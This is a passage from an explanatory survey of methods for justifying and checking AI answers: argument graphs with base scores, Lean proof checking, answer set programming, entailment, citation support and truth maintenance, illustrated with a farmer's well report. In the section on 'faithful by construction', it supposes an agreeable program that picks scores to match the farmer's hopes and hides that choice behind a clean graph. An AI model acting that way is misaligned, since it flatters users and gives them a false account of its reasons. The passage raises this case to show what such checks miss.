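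Reading 0.84 as a probability of 84% would be a mistake. Another gradual semantics, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers before it adjusts the base score. For the same graph and base scores, it gives the claim a strength of 0.66 with the log entry and 0.63 without it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which describes software agents that weigh arguments about how to label an organisation's data, calls the arguments' strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Its formula gives any argument without supporters or attackers a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if the base score was 0.

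### Where the base scores come from

ArgLLMs get their base scores by prompting the model for them. More elaborate methods have the model write ten versions of an argument and estimate the model's confidence from how much the versions differ. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods with direct prompting across 36 combinations of model, dataset and ArgLLM settings. Direct prompting was the most accurate in 25 combinations and was never significantly worse than the best method. The study used small models and ran each combination only once.

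In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the base scores were obtained. With GPT-4o mini, a depth of 1 and a neutral claim, asking the model for base scores gave an accuracy of 74.8% on a set of claims about common misconceptions. One alternative gave 51.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

The ArgLLM prompt asks the model to consider both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes its parent, so it is not entirely clear what a base score measures. A score of 0.8 for the laboratory report could reflect doubt that the report is genuine, or doubt that an old sample shows the level in the well today. The farmer would need different evidence to settle each doubt. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, test a version that scores these separately, with a base score for the argument and a weight for its link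 to the parent. A report that is almost certainly genuine might get 0.95, and its link to the claim 0.84. Their product is about 0.8, so the claim's strength hardly changes, but the farmer can now see that most of the doubt concerns the link.

The base scores can also come from training. The 2026 system from Freedman and colleagues learns to score arguments so that DF-QuAD gives true claims a strength near 1, false ones near 0 and uncertain ones near 0.5. It then trains the model that writes the arguments, with a reward that depends on whether the resulting strength falls in the right range. On two datasets, the system improved on other argument-based methods and was competitive with direct answers.

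This training rewards whatever scores lead to the correct verdict, so a high score could reflect the model's opinion of the claim rather than its judgement of the argument. Two optional terms in the training might limit this. One penalises different scores for paraphrases of the same argument, and the other penalises departures from a ranking supplied in advance.

### Accuracy against ordinary answers

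Freedman and colleagues tested the original ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical examination questions. They compared ArgLLMs with direct answers, the model's confidence in the claim, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the better of the two depths shown for ArgLLMs.

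| Model and dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence in the claim | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78 | 79 | 79 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 75 | 74 | 67 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74 | 72 | 71 | 65 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 85 | 82 | 76 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. That holds for the last column, where the model also chooses a base score for the claim. But a model that scores the claim has largely answered the question already. On MedClaim, GPT-4o mini's confidence in the claim gave 71% accuracy both on its own and with the graph added. When the claim started at 0.5, so that the result depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 65%.

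A high starting score also makes the verdict hard to overturn. If the model gives the well claim a starting score of 0.9, the verdict changes only when the combined attack exceeds the combined support by more than 0.44.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has three small models write arguments about a claim, merges the arguments into one graph, and uses GPT-4o mini to assign their base scores. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. With this change, the best version reached 83.7% on TruthfulClaim, 80.4% on StrategyClaim and 73.3% on MedClaim, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. Ng and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the medical claims because the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write good arguments.

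Another approach tries to make the scores more comparable. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, hold a tournament in which a judge model picks the more persuasive of each supporter and each attacker. They turn the results into relative strengths θ with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors:

P(argument i beats argument j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Each argument's new base score is the average of its old score and its θ. In one medical example, two arguments began with equal scores and ended at 0.7 and 0.4, which changed the verdict from false to true.

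ART usually did better than a plain ArgLLM, and it helped some small models a lot. With arguments from Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 75.6% on the misconceptions, against 70.4% for that model's chain of thought. But the judge was the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. When the 8B model judged its own arguments, ART fell to 68.2%. When the 70B model both wrote and judged the arguments, ART scored 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4% on the three datasets, while the model's ordinary answers scored 76.0%, 82.4% and 83.6% with the better kind of prompt. Much of the benefit for small models therefore seems to come from the stronger judge. Asking for the more persuasive argument is also risky, since a persuasive argument can be wrong.

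All these models are now old. Han and colleagues used a more recent one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six datasets of debates and discussions, with questions such as which side won or how the US Supreme Court ruled. ArgLLMs scored 65.7% at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2, while direct answers scored 74.4%. Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, scored 78.4%. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the claim's base score from a separate model that specialises in choosing between given answers. That model scored 77.0% by itself, so the full method, including the graph, added only 1.4 points. These scores measure how accurately each method predicted outcomes, not how well it judged what is true.

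Argument graphs give people a set of reasons they can inspect and change. Accuracy alone doesn't justify using them, because at best they match a good direct answer or improve on it slightly, and they need many more calls to the model.

### Evidence from documents, and arguments that repeat it

An ArgLLM asked about the well can use only what the model learned in training, which did not include the laboratory report. ArgRAG, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, uses passages retrieved from documents. According to Han and colleagues, the model labels how each passage bears on the claim and on the other passages, and every passage gets the same base score of 0.5. The links can form loops, so the program applies quadratic energy repeatedly until the strengths stop changing.

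Equal base scores remove one way the model could bias the result, but they also give a laboratory report no more initial weight than an anonymous comment on a farming website. Han and colleagues found that on some datasets, ArgRAG was less accurate than giving the model the same passages and asking for an answer.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) added retrieved news articles to the ArgLLM's prompts and asked it about future events in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*. The effect on accuracy varied widely. With summaries from the *New York Times*, one model improved from 68% to 81% on one set of questions, while another fell from 75% to 44% on a different set.

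They also combine the graphs of several ArgLLMs, which raises the problem of the copied report again. Their program measures how similar two arguments are in meaning. If the arguments are similar enough and both support, or both attack, the same parent, the program merges them and can average their base scores. In the well example, it would merge the report and the county's copy into one supporter with a base score of 0.8, and the claim would return to 0.84.

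But comparing meanings is no substitute for tracing each argument to its source, because arguments can be similar in meaning without sharing one. If a second laboratory tested the well independently and also found 6 mg/L, its report would read much like the first, and the program would probably merge them and discard good evidence. The county page might say only that local wells meet federal standards, and the program could then keep it as a separate argument. MArgE has an optional merging step of the same kind, which lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average.

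### Contesting a conclusion

A system is contestable if its conclusion changes in a predictable way when a user corrects one of its reasons. The farmer can tell an ordinary chatbot that the sample predates the flood, but nothing guarantees how its answer will change.

Freedman and colleagues define contestability for QBAFs by counting the attacks on the path from an argument to the claim. An even number, including zero, makes it a "pro" argument, and an odd number makes it a "con" argument. In the well graph, the report and the log entry are pro arguments and the flood objection is a con argument. They then define two properties:

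- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both. In one of their examples, the model Mixtral gave a base score of 0.9 to an attacking argument that contained a fallacy, so it judged a true claim to be false. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

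The two properties guarantee less than a user might expect, because a correction that has no effect also satisfies them. Suppose the log entry has a base score of 1. The flood objection then ends with a strength of 0 whatever its own base score is, so the farmer can't change the claim's strength by raising that score. The farmer has to challenge the log entry instead. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require the claim's strength to change.

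The properties also hold for bad corrections. A farmer who is tired of carrying bottled water can lower the objection's score just as easily as one who has learned when the sample was taken. It would be sensible to ask users for a reason whenever they change a number, and to keep that reason in the graph where others can dispute it.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool that works this way, though it doesn't ask for reasons. The tool draws the graph, and users can move a slider to change a base score, add a supporter or attacker, or upload a PDF for the model to draw on. They can also type an objection into a chat window and let the tool place it in the graph. This last option is the most convenient, but it relies on the model again. If the model attaches the flood objection to the claim instead of the report, the tool will apply the formula correctly to the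 wrong graph. The tool is a prototype, and the paper reports no tests with users.

A correction in ArgLLM-App changes only one graph. If another farmer later asks about a sample from the same laboratory, the model will write a new graph and may well repeat the mistake. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call this local contestability. They define a method as globally contestable if it has an interpretable mechanism that a user can correct on the basis of one case so that the method performs better on other cases of the same kind.

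### ArgEval: one graph for many cases

Dejl and colleagues' own system, ArgEval, achieves this by building its graphs before it receives any cases. They applied it to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read the relevant pages of four clinical guidelines and listed 179 treatments. The researchers kept nine, all single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned.

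For each treatment, the model then wrote a general graph of arguments for and against it and attached a condition to each argument. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain with a critical function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of how well they can manage daily life.

The model reads a patient's description and extracts the details that the conditions mention. An ordinary program then removes each argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with everything attached to that argument, and DF-QuAD computes a score for the treatment from what remains. A general graph for wells could include the argument "the report no longer shows the level in the well", with the condition that there has been a flood since sampling. The argument would then appear whenever the condition holds, whether or not the owner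 thought of it.

The test used 360 short patient descriptions, which covered every combination of four ages, three states of a genetic marker, five levels of daily functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. With nine treatments for each description, that makes 3,240 recommendations. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist helped write and reviewed. The main measure is the match rate, the share of scores that fall in the right range: 0.5 to 1 for a recommended treatment, 0.25 to 0.75 for one that doctors might recommend, and 0 to 0.5 for one they wouldn't.

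| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with the guidelines | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ArgEval, depth 1 | 0.691 | 0.881 |
| ArgEval, depth 1, with argument scheme | 0.801 | 0.862 |
| ArgEval, depth 2 | 0.849 | 0.789 |
| ArgEval, depth 2, with argument scheme | 0.701 | 0.882 |

The best match rate, 0.882, beats the better plain model by about 14 recommendations out of 3,240, a very small margin for the best of many versions. With gpt-oss-20b, none of the versions did as well as the plain model. A high match rate is also easy to get, because the ranges overlap so much that a system scoring every treatment at exactly 0.5 would match every label, if the ranges include their end points. Dejl and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments. The version with the best match rate did well on that too, scoring 0.977 out of 1 against 0.953 for the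 plain Qwen model.

Under the argument scheme in the table, doctors generally recommend a treatment if it benefits the patient overall and no incompatible alternative is better. Its critical questions cover reasons to avoid the treatment, evidence of benefit in the guidelines, and better alternatives. Using the scheme raised the match rate in two of the table's four comparisons and lowered it in the other two, by as much as 0.15. Dejl and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so some of these differences may be due to luck in how a particular set of graphs turned out. A flaw or a lucky base score in a general graph affects every patient the graph covers.

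In four further comparisons, the model also chose a base score for the treatment, and the scheme helped in all four. But scoring the treatment made every version of ArgEval worse, whereas scoring the claim had made ArgLLMs better. Dejl and colleagues think this is because a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. An ArgLLM scores the same claim it has to judge, so its starting score already reflects the model's answer.

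ArgEval also takes little compute to run, since it writes its arguments only once. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the plain model that generated the least.

To demonstrate global contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a version with a middling match rate of 0.801 and examined its advice for an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It wrongly ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above temozolomide, a suitable chemotherapy drug. In the radiotherapy graph, two arguments correctly stated that a lower dose suits older patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. Dejl and colleagues raised the base scores of the opposing arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. The surgery graph already contained the right objections, but the model hadn't applied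 them to a tumour in the thalamus. They fixed this by rewording the descriptions of two details the model extracts.

These changes came from studying one case, and they raised the match rate for all 360 patients from 0.801 to 0.878, a gain of about 250 recommendations. This is the strongest result in the paper, and ordinary chatbots offer nothing comparable.

Some features of the test made such a gain easier to achieve. A third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus, so one repair to the surgery advice could affect 120 patients. Dejl and colleagues also knew the right answers for the patient they examined, while a doctor with a real patient may not know them. Even with the gain, the improved system scored only about the same as the plain model, at 0.8784 against 0.8775.

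The formula determines in advance what changing a base score will do, but nobody can prove how a language model will respond to a reworded description. A log with an ambiguous date column would need the description reworded. Someone would have to tell the model to extract the date when the bottle was filled and ignore the date when it arrived, then check that the model does so. The correction would help every later customer of that laboratory, or mislead them all if the person who made it was mistaken about the column.

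### "Faithful by construction"

Dejl and colleagues write that the explanations from ArgEval, ArgLLMs and ArgRAG are "faithful by construction", meaning that the method guarantees that the explanations match what determined the output. The ArgLLMs paper draws an analogy with a decision tree, a program that reaches its answer by following a fixed series of yes-or-no rules. The rules explain the answer faithfully because the program uses nothing else to reach it.

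The claim is correct for the last stage of the process. Anyone can recompute the 0.84 by hand, and removing the log entry always gives 0.66. With chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, a model can write down one set of reasons and base its answer on others.

But the formula uses only the numbers and the links. Someone could replace the text of the report argument with "wells are usually fine", keep the base score of 0.8, and still get 0.84 for the claim. The text explains the result only as far as it explains the base score, which came from a language model whose workings are still obscure.

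Suppose the agreeable program from the first section builds an ArgLLM graph. It detects that the farmer hopes for good news, so it gives the flood objection a base score of 0.1 without checking the log. The report ends at 0.72 and the claim at 0.86. The graph shows exactly how the scores lead to 0.86, but not that the program chose 0.1 because of the farmer's hopes. The program could even choose its answer first and then write whatever arguments produce it.

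The analogy with a decision tree is therefore weak for ArgLLMs, because a tree's rules exist before the case arrives, while an ArgLLM's model writes a new graph for each claim. ArgEval comes closer, because it can't adjust its arguments or base scores to suit a particular patient. The model still reads the patient's description and could misreport a detail, but a doctor can check a short list of details against the notes.

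The 2026 paper by Freedman and colleagues makes a narrower claim, that the verdict is faithful "to the arguments and scores", and calls this "procedural faithfulness". The claim is accurate as long as the formula determines the verdict. It wouldn't cover Qlt-Arg, another method from Han and colleagues, which works out which pieces of evidence survive attack and then passes everything to a language model, which can ignore the graph when it gives the final answer. A version that first uses the graph to filter the evidence improved on simple retrieval in all six of their comparisons, but a language model still chooses the answer. Finding out whether the arguments and scores themselves depend on the evidence takes an experiment, such as changing the report from 6 to 14 and having the model build the graph again.

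Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, argue that none of this should matter much, because nobody can observe the processes in a human brain either, and people get by with judging each other's arguments. Their system turns written risk assessments into graphs of claims without base scores, and they add trusted facts that can attack those claims. This approach has a lot to recommend it as an account of justification rather than of explanation.

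But a graph with unexplained base scores also falls short of that standard. If the farmer asks why the flood objection gets 0.6 rather than 0.9, the only answer an ArgLLM can give is that the model assigned it 0.6. A record of past accuracy probably can't supply a better number for one farmer's memory, but the system can calculate how much the number matters. With the log entry at 0.75, the claim's score stays between 0.80 and 0.90 whatever base score the objection has. Without the log entry, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. So the farmer would do better to find out what the date in the log means than to argue about the 0.6.

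## Checking single steps: formal proof, entailment and citation

An argument graph can show how its parts combine and still contain a link that doesn't hold. DF-QuAD raised the well claim from 0.5 to 0.84 without checking that the laboratory report supports it. How much a check can guarantee depends on the language the step is written in. If the step is in a formal language, a proof assistant can check whether it is correct. If a language model has translated the step into rules, a solver can determine what follows from the rules, but not whether the translation is right. If the step stays in ordinary language, the checker is usually another language model, and someone has to measure its error rate.

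### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which was used in several recent AI results, relies on a small component called the kernel. The kernel receives each proof as a complete chain of steps and accepts the theorem only if every step follows, by the fixed rules of Lean's logic, from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Authors rarely write out the whole chain. They use tactics, programs that search for a proof or fill in routine parts. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. For the same reason, the reader does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model.

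In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth. Its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but isn't smooth at zero, where its tangent is vertical. For a counterexample, the model had to construct a space and rule out every smooth match with the sphere.

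*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counts 327,902 lines in the Lean library released with the papers. Someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false needs to read just the short final theorem and the definitions it uses, which come from Lean's main mathematics library. Even this takes some knowledge, since the formal version of the conjecture covers every smooth space that is homotopy equivalent to the sphere, which is a looser relation than a continuous match. The difference is harmless here because the proof also shows that its counterexample matches the sphere continuously.

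Go Check Yourself lists the definitions inside the proof as still to be inspected. Mathematicians will need them to understand the argument. But the final theorem doesn't mention them, so a badly chosen definition couldn't change what the theorem means.

The Lean proof covers less than the papers do. It establishes that one such sphere exists, while the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many. It also uses a different method, counting objects called monopoles, whereas the lead paper uses Khovanov homology. Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the Khovanov argument, points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this argument has no Lean proof yet, and invites others to help write one. A system that cited the Lean proof as its reason for "there are infinitely many" would be citing a valid proof of a weaker claim.

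The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that states the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches the one in this file exactly, including every definition it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. This would catch a submission that redefined "sphere" to make the theorem easier to prove.

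Kernels can have bugs too. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of one in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted it because its kernel skipped a check, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Running two up-to-date kernels makes such an error much less likely, though The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit bugs in both.

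### Whether the formal statement is the one intended

A kernel cannot check whether a formal theorem states what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is nonempty. The third is trivially true because it requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, and that can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of this third version, and a system could then present it as a proof of the original sentence.

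Such mistakes are common when language models do the translating. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean could read it as a well-formed statement) and two language models from different families agreed that it kept the meaning. One system was an agent that could use Lean while it worked. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were faithful for only 57.7%. The true figure for faithful translations may be a little higher, since the two models rejected some translations that people accepted.

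Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning. The messages help a model write a translation that compiles, but it may not mean the same thing as the original sentence.

This is a particular problem when the original contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In twelve cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't fit. The faulty step wouldn't compile, so the system kept revising its translation until it did, and in doing so corrected the slip, even though it had been told to preserve the student's meaning. A system that checked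 its own justification this way could fix a bad step in the formal version, approve it, and still show the user the uncorrected step.

A proof assistant is little help in the well case. It could prove that the well is within the limit if the level in the well equals the figure in the report. But that only confirms that 6 is less than 10, and the farmer doubts that the report's figure matches the level in the well.

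### Rules with exceptions, and a solver's feedback

Answer set programming handles the farmer's doubt better because its rules can have exceptions. The solver would treat the reading of 6 mg/L as the well's current level unless it could derive that something had changed the water since sampling.

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, most of the benefit came from letting the model revise its program using the solver's output. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy was 51.3% for direct answers, 54.6% for programs without revisions and 78.0% for programs with revisions.

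The choice of logic also mattered. On one set of problems with defaults and exceptions, accuracy was 35.8% with a solver that can't withdraw a conclusion and 92.9% with answer set programming under the same conditions. Guessing would have given 33.3%. With the first solver, the model answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the problems. In the well example, a solver of that kind couldn't conclude anything without a statement that nothing had changed the water.

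The solver's feedback helped much more with programs that wouldn't run than with programs that gave wrong answers. On three sets of puzzles, the number of final programs that wouldn't run fell from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, partly because some programs that had failed to run now ran but had other errors. The model also had to decide when to stop revising, and it sometimes approved wrong answers. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3. Newer models probably do better, but the solver can't make this judgement for them.

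### Entailment trees

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. In an entailment tree, the leaves are facts, and each higher statement should be entailed by the statements directly below it. EntailmentBank, a dataset that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a model can build such a tree from a conclusion and a set of sentences. A later system, Entailer, generated its own premises for an answer. It then prompted itself to judge whether each premise was true and whether the premises entailed the answer.

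Entailer checks the right two things, whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, and it is useful to keep these checks separate. For example, a farmer can believe that the report gives 6 mg/L and still doubt that this shows anything about today's water. But a model that runs both checks on its own argument may repeat the mistake it made when producing the argument.

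In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite arguments as lists of premises that guarantee the conclusion. Another model translated each list into logic, and a solver checked whether the conclusion followed. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort succeeded 80.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.8% and gpt-oss-120b 40.8%. Even when explicitly asked for premises that guarantee the conclusion, these models often failed to provide them. The solver's results depend on accurate translations, but a human expert judged 99% of a sample of 209 translations to be correct.

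### Making hidden premises explicit

Rewriting an argument in this way is called argument reconstruction. It adds the premises that the author left unstated until the whole argument is valid, meaning that the premises entail the conclusion. There is always a way to do this, because one can add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Here is the well argument before and after:

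| | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise | The report gives 6 mg/L | The report gives 6 mg/L |
| Added premise | | If the report gives 6 mg/L, the well is within the limit |
| Conclusion | The well is within the limit | The well is within the limit |

The step is now beyond dispute, but the argument is no stronger. The farmer who mentions the flood now attacks the added premise instead of the step, so an undercutting attack has become an undermining one. The same change would make "the water tastes fine, so the nitrate level is low" valid. A validity check would pass both arguments, and a system could get a perfect score on it by adding a conditional premise to every step.

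Reconstruction is useful when the added premise gives the reader something to investigate. "The bottle was filled at this well, and nothing has changed the water since" would also close most of the gap, and the farmer can check both halves of it. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) reconstruct an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college doesn't want to lose tuition fees. Their system adds the premise that the teacher must follow the board's directives. This helps the reader notice that the teacher might refuse, which is easy to overlook in the original wording. They warn that the method can also add trivial premises, which someone must filter out.

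Ryu and colleagues automated the process in a system called GAAR. A language model first looks for fallacies and writes a reconstruction. After the translation into logic, the solver checks validity and removes premises that no proof of the conclusion needs. The model turns the result back into sentences, and a judge model compares them with the original argument. If the judge finds a distorted, missing or unnecessary premise, the process starts again. An earlier version turned 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalise from particular cases, into deductive ones. A typical distortion replaced "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" with "All medicines reduce cold symptoms", which makes the argument valid but absurd.

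Every reconstruction from GAAR passed the validity test, as expected, since GAAR keeps revising each one until it passes. Faithfulness to the original was harder to improve. When the judge preferred one reconstruction, it chose GPT-5.2's 48.8% of the time and GAAR's 51.2%.

The researchers then used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments as training data. On average, the original text left about 41% of the premises unstated. They trained two small Qwen3 models on the reconstructions and then on seven tasks, such as judging which argument is more convincing or whether a legal argument is correct. Both models did better on all seven tasks than when trained on the tasks alone. Scores rose most on the legal task, from 47.2 to 58.5 out of 100 for the smaller model and from 54.7 to 62.9 for the larger. Every other gain was below five points.

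Those gains are from a low starting point. The smaller instruction-tuned Qwen3 model scored 65.4 on the legal task, and training it on the reconstructions lowered this to 61.8. Ryu and colleagues also left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them made the results worse. All seven tasks use other people's arguments, so it remains unknown whether this training would help a model notice gaps in its own arguments.

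### Citations that don't support the sentence

Most premises about the world need a source. A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the sentence. A program can usually detect the first failure by trying to open the link, but detecting the second requires someone to read the source.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) brings together measurements of the second kind of failure in AI systems that search the web and write reports. On 100 research tasks from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another 100 tasks, taken from real use of the search service Perplexity and published in 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These scores come from a marking scheme,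 so they don't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong. Together, the results suggest that a reader should expect several unsupported sentences in a long report, even from a good system.

More searching may make citations less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested reports from 14 models by checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim (factual accuracy). As the models searched more deeply, factual accuracy consistently fell, while the other two measures hardly changed. A reader who checked only that the links led to relevant pages would not notice the decline.

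The county web page could pass the same superficial checks, because it exists and concerns nitrate in local wells. But if it reports only that wells in the county generally meet the limit, it doesn't support a claim about this particular well. It would help if the system showed each claim with a quotation of the passage it relies on. A program could then confirm that the quoted words occur in the source, and the farmer could see that they don't mention the well. The quotation needs enough context to be understood, such as the column heading above a date in the log.

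### Argument graphs checked by another model

Designers commonly ask a second language model to review an argument graph before a system uses it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured how well this works for structural faults. They took correct graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and added one fault at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to something that doesn't exist, or a loop of support. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times, and an ordinary program checked the same graphs by fixed rules.

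| Fault | Graphs | Model found it at least once | Model found it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to nothing | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Loop of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model was very good at finding these faults, but it also reported faults in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on 6% of them it gave different verdicts when run on the same graph again. The program found every fault, made no false reports of faults, and took about a millisecond, compared with almost three seconds for the model.

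When structural faults are rare, a false alarm rate of 10% can make most of the model's alarms false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 graphs have a structural fault. The model would flag about 49 of them, but also about 93 of the 950 sound graphs, so roughly two thirds of the graphs it flagged would be sound. A system that revised its graph after every flag would mostly be changing sound graphs.

Some of the false alarms concerned exceptions, the kind of premise the farmer's objection introduces. The model flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an exception and 5.6% of those that didn't. Although the prompt explained how exceptions work, the model sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it, and reported that the argument defeated itself.

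Bąba and Chudziak propose running the exact checks on every graph first, then using an ASPIC+ solver to see whether the main claim survives the attacks in the graph. A language model would review only what these tools can't decide, such as whether the graph matches the text, and people would settle the cases that remain in doubt. This order makes sense because each exact check takes almost no compute and leaves the model fewer judgments to get wrong. But they tested only the exact checks and the model reviewer, on graphs with at most ten nodes. They didn't measure how well the model judges whether a premise supports its conclusion, which is the harder and more important question.

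The exact checks also depend on what the designer thought to specify. When the same model built its own graphs, it always used a permitted value in fields that had a fixed list of them. The field for the argument scheme had no such list, so the program accepted any text there, and in 24 of the 112 graphs the model entered something that isn't a scheme. A well graph with a single "date" field would have the same weakness. If the designer required separate fields for the sampling date and the arrival date, the program could report that the log supplies only one of them, unless the model had copied the same date into both.

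## Revising conclusions when a reason is withdrawn

A justification can pass every check and later lose one of its premises. Suppose that a month after the test, the laboratory tells the farmer it is withdrawing its report because its instrument was faulty. The farmer now needs to know whether there is still good reason to think the well is within the limit. The farmer may also have relied on the report for other decisions, such as not buying a filter. A system can determine which conclusions are still justified only if it recorded which ones depended on the report and what other support each had. If it kept only a list of conclusions, it would have to redo all its reasoning or guess.

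### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Programs that record which conclusions depend on which reasons are called truth maintenance systems. Jon Doyle published the best-known early design in 1979, and *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) outlines it before proposing another. In Doyle's design, a problem solver draws inferences and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, which determines which statements are currently supported. The truth maintenance system treats statements as symbols and does not analyze their content, so a language model could serve as the problem solver.

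Each statement has a node, which is "in" if the system accepts the statement and "out" if it doesn't. A justification for a node lists some nodes that must be in and others that must be out. The justification is valid when all these conditions hold, and one valid justification is enough to make a node in. The second list allows defeasible reasoning because it contains the nodes that would defeat the step if they were in. These labels resemble those of grounded semantics, but they apply to statements and their reasons rather than to arguments and attacks.

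In the well case, suppose a second laboratory took its own sample in the same week and found 7 mg/L.

| Node | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The first reading is right | The first report exists | The first report is faulty |
| The second reading is right | The second report exists | The second report is faulty |
| The well is within the limit (justification 1) | The first reading is right | The water has changed since sampling |
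| The well is within the limit (justification 2) | The second reading is right | The water has changed since sampling |
| The well is within the limit (justification 3) | The neighbour's well is within the limit | |
| The neighbour's well is within the limit | The well is within the limit | |
| The farmer needs no filter | The well is within the limit | |

The two reports exist, so their nodes are in. Nothing yet supports the statements in the last column, so they are out, and everything in the first column is in. When the first laboratory withdraws its report, the program relabels the nodes:

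1. The withdrawal is a reason to think that the first report is faulty, so that node goes in.
2. The first reading loses its only justification and goes out.
3. The program follows the records forward and removes the label from every node whose current support relied on the first reading. These are the claim about the well, the claim about the neighbour's well and the statement about the filter.
4. It labels a node "in" again if a justification for it is valid on the labels that remain. The second reading is still in, so the claim about the well goes back in, and the other two follow.
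5. Any node that still has no label goes out.

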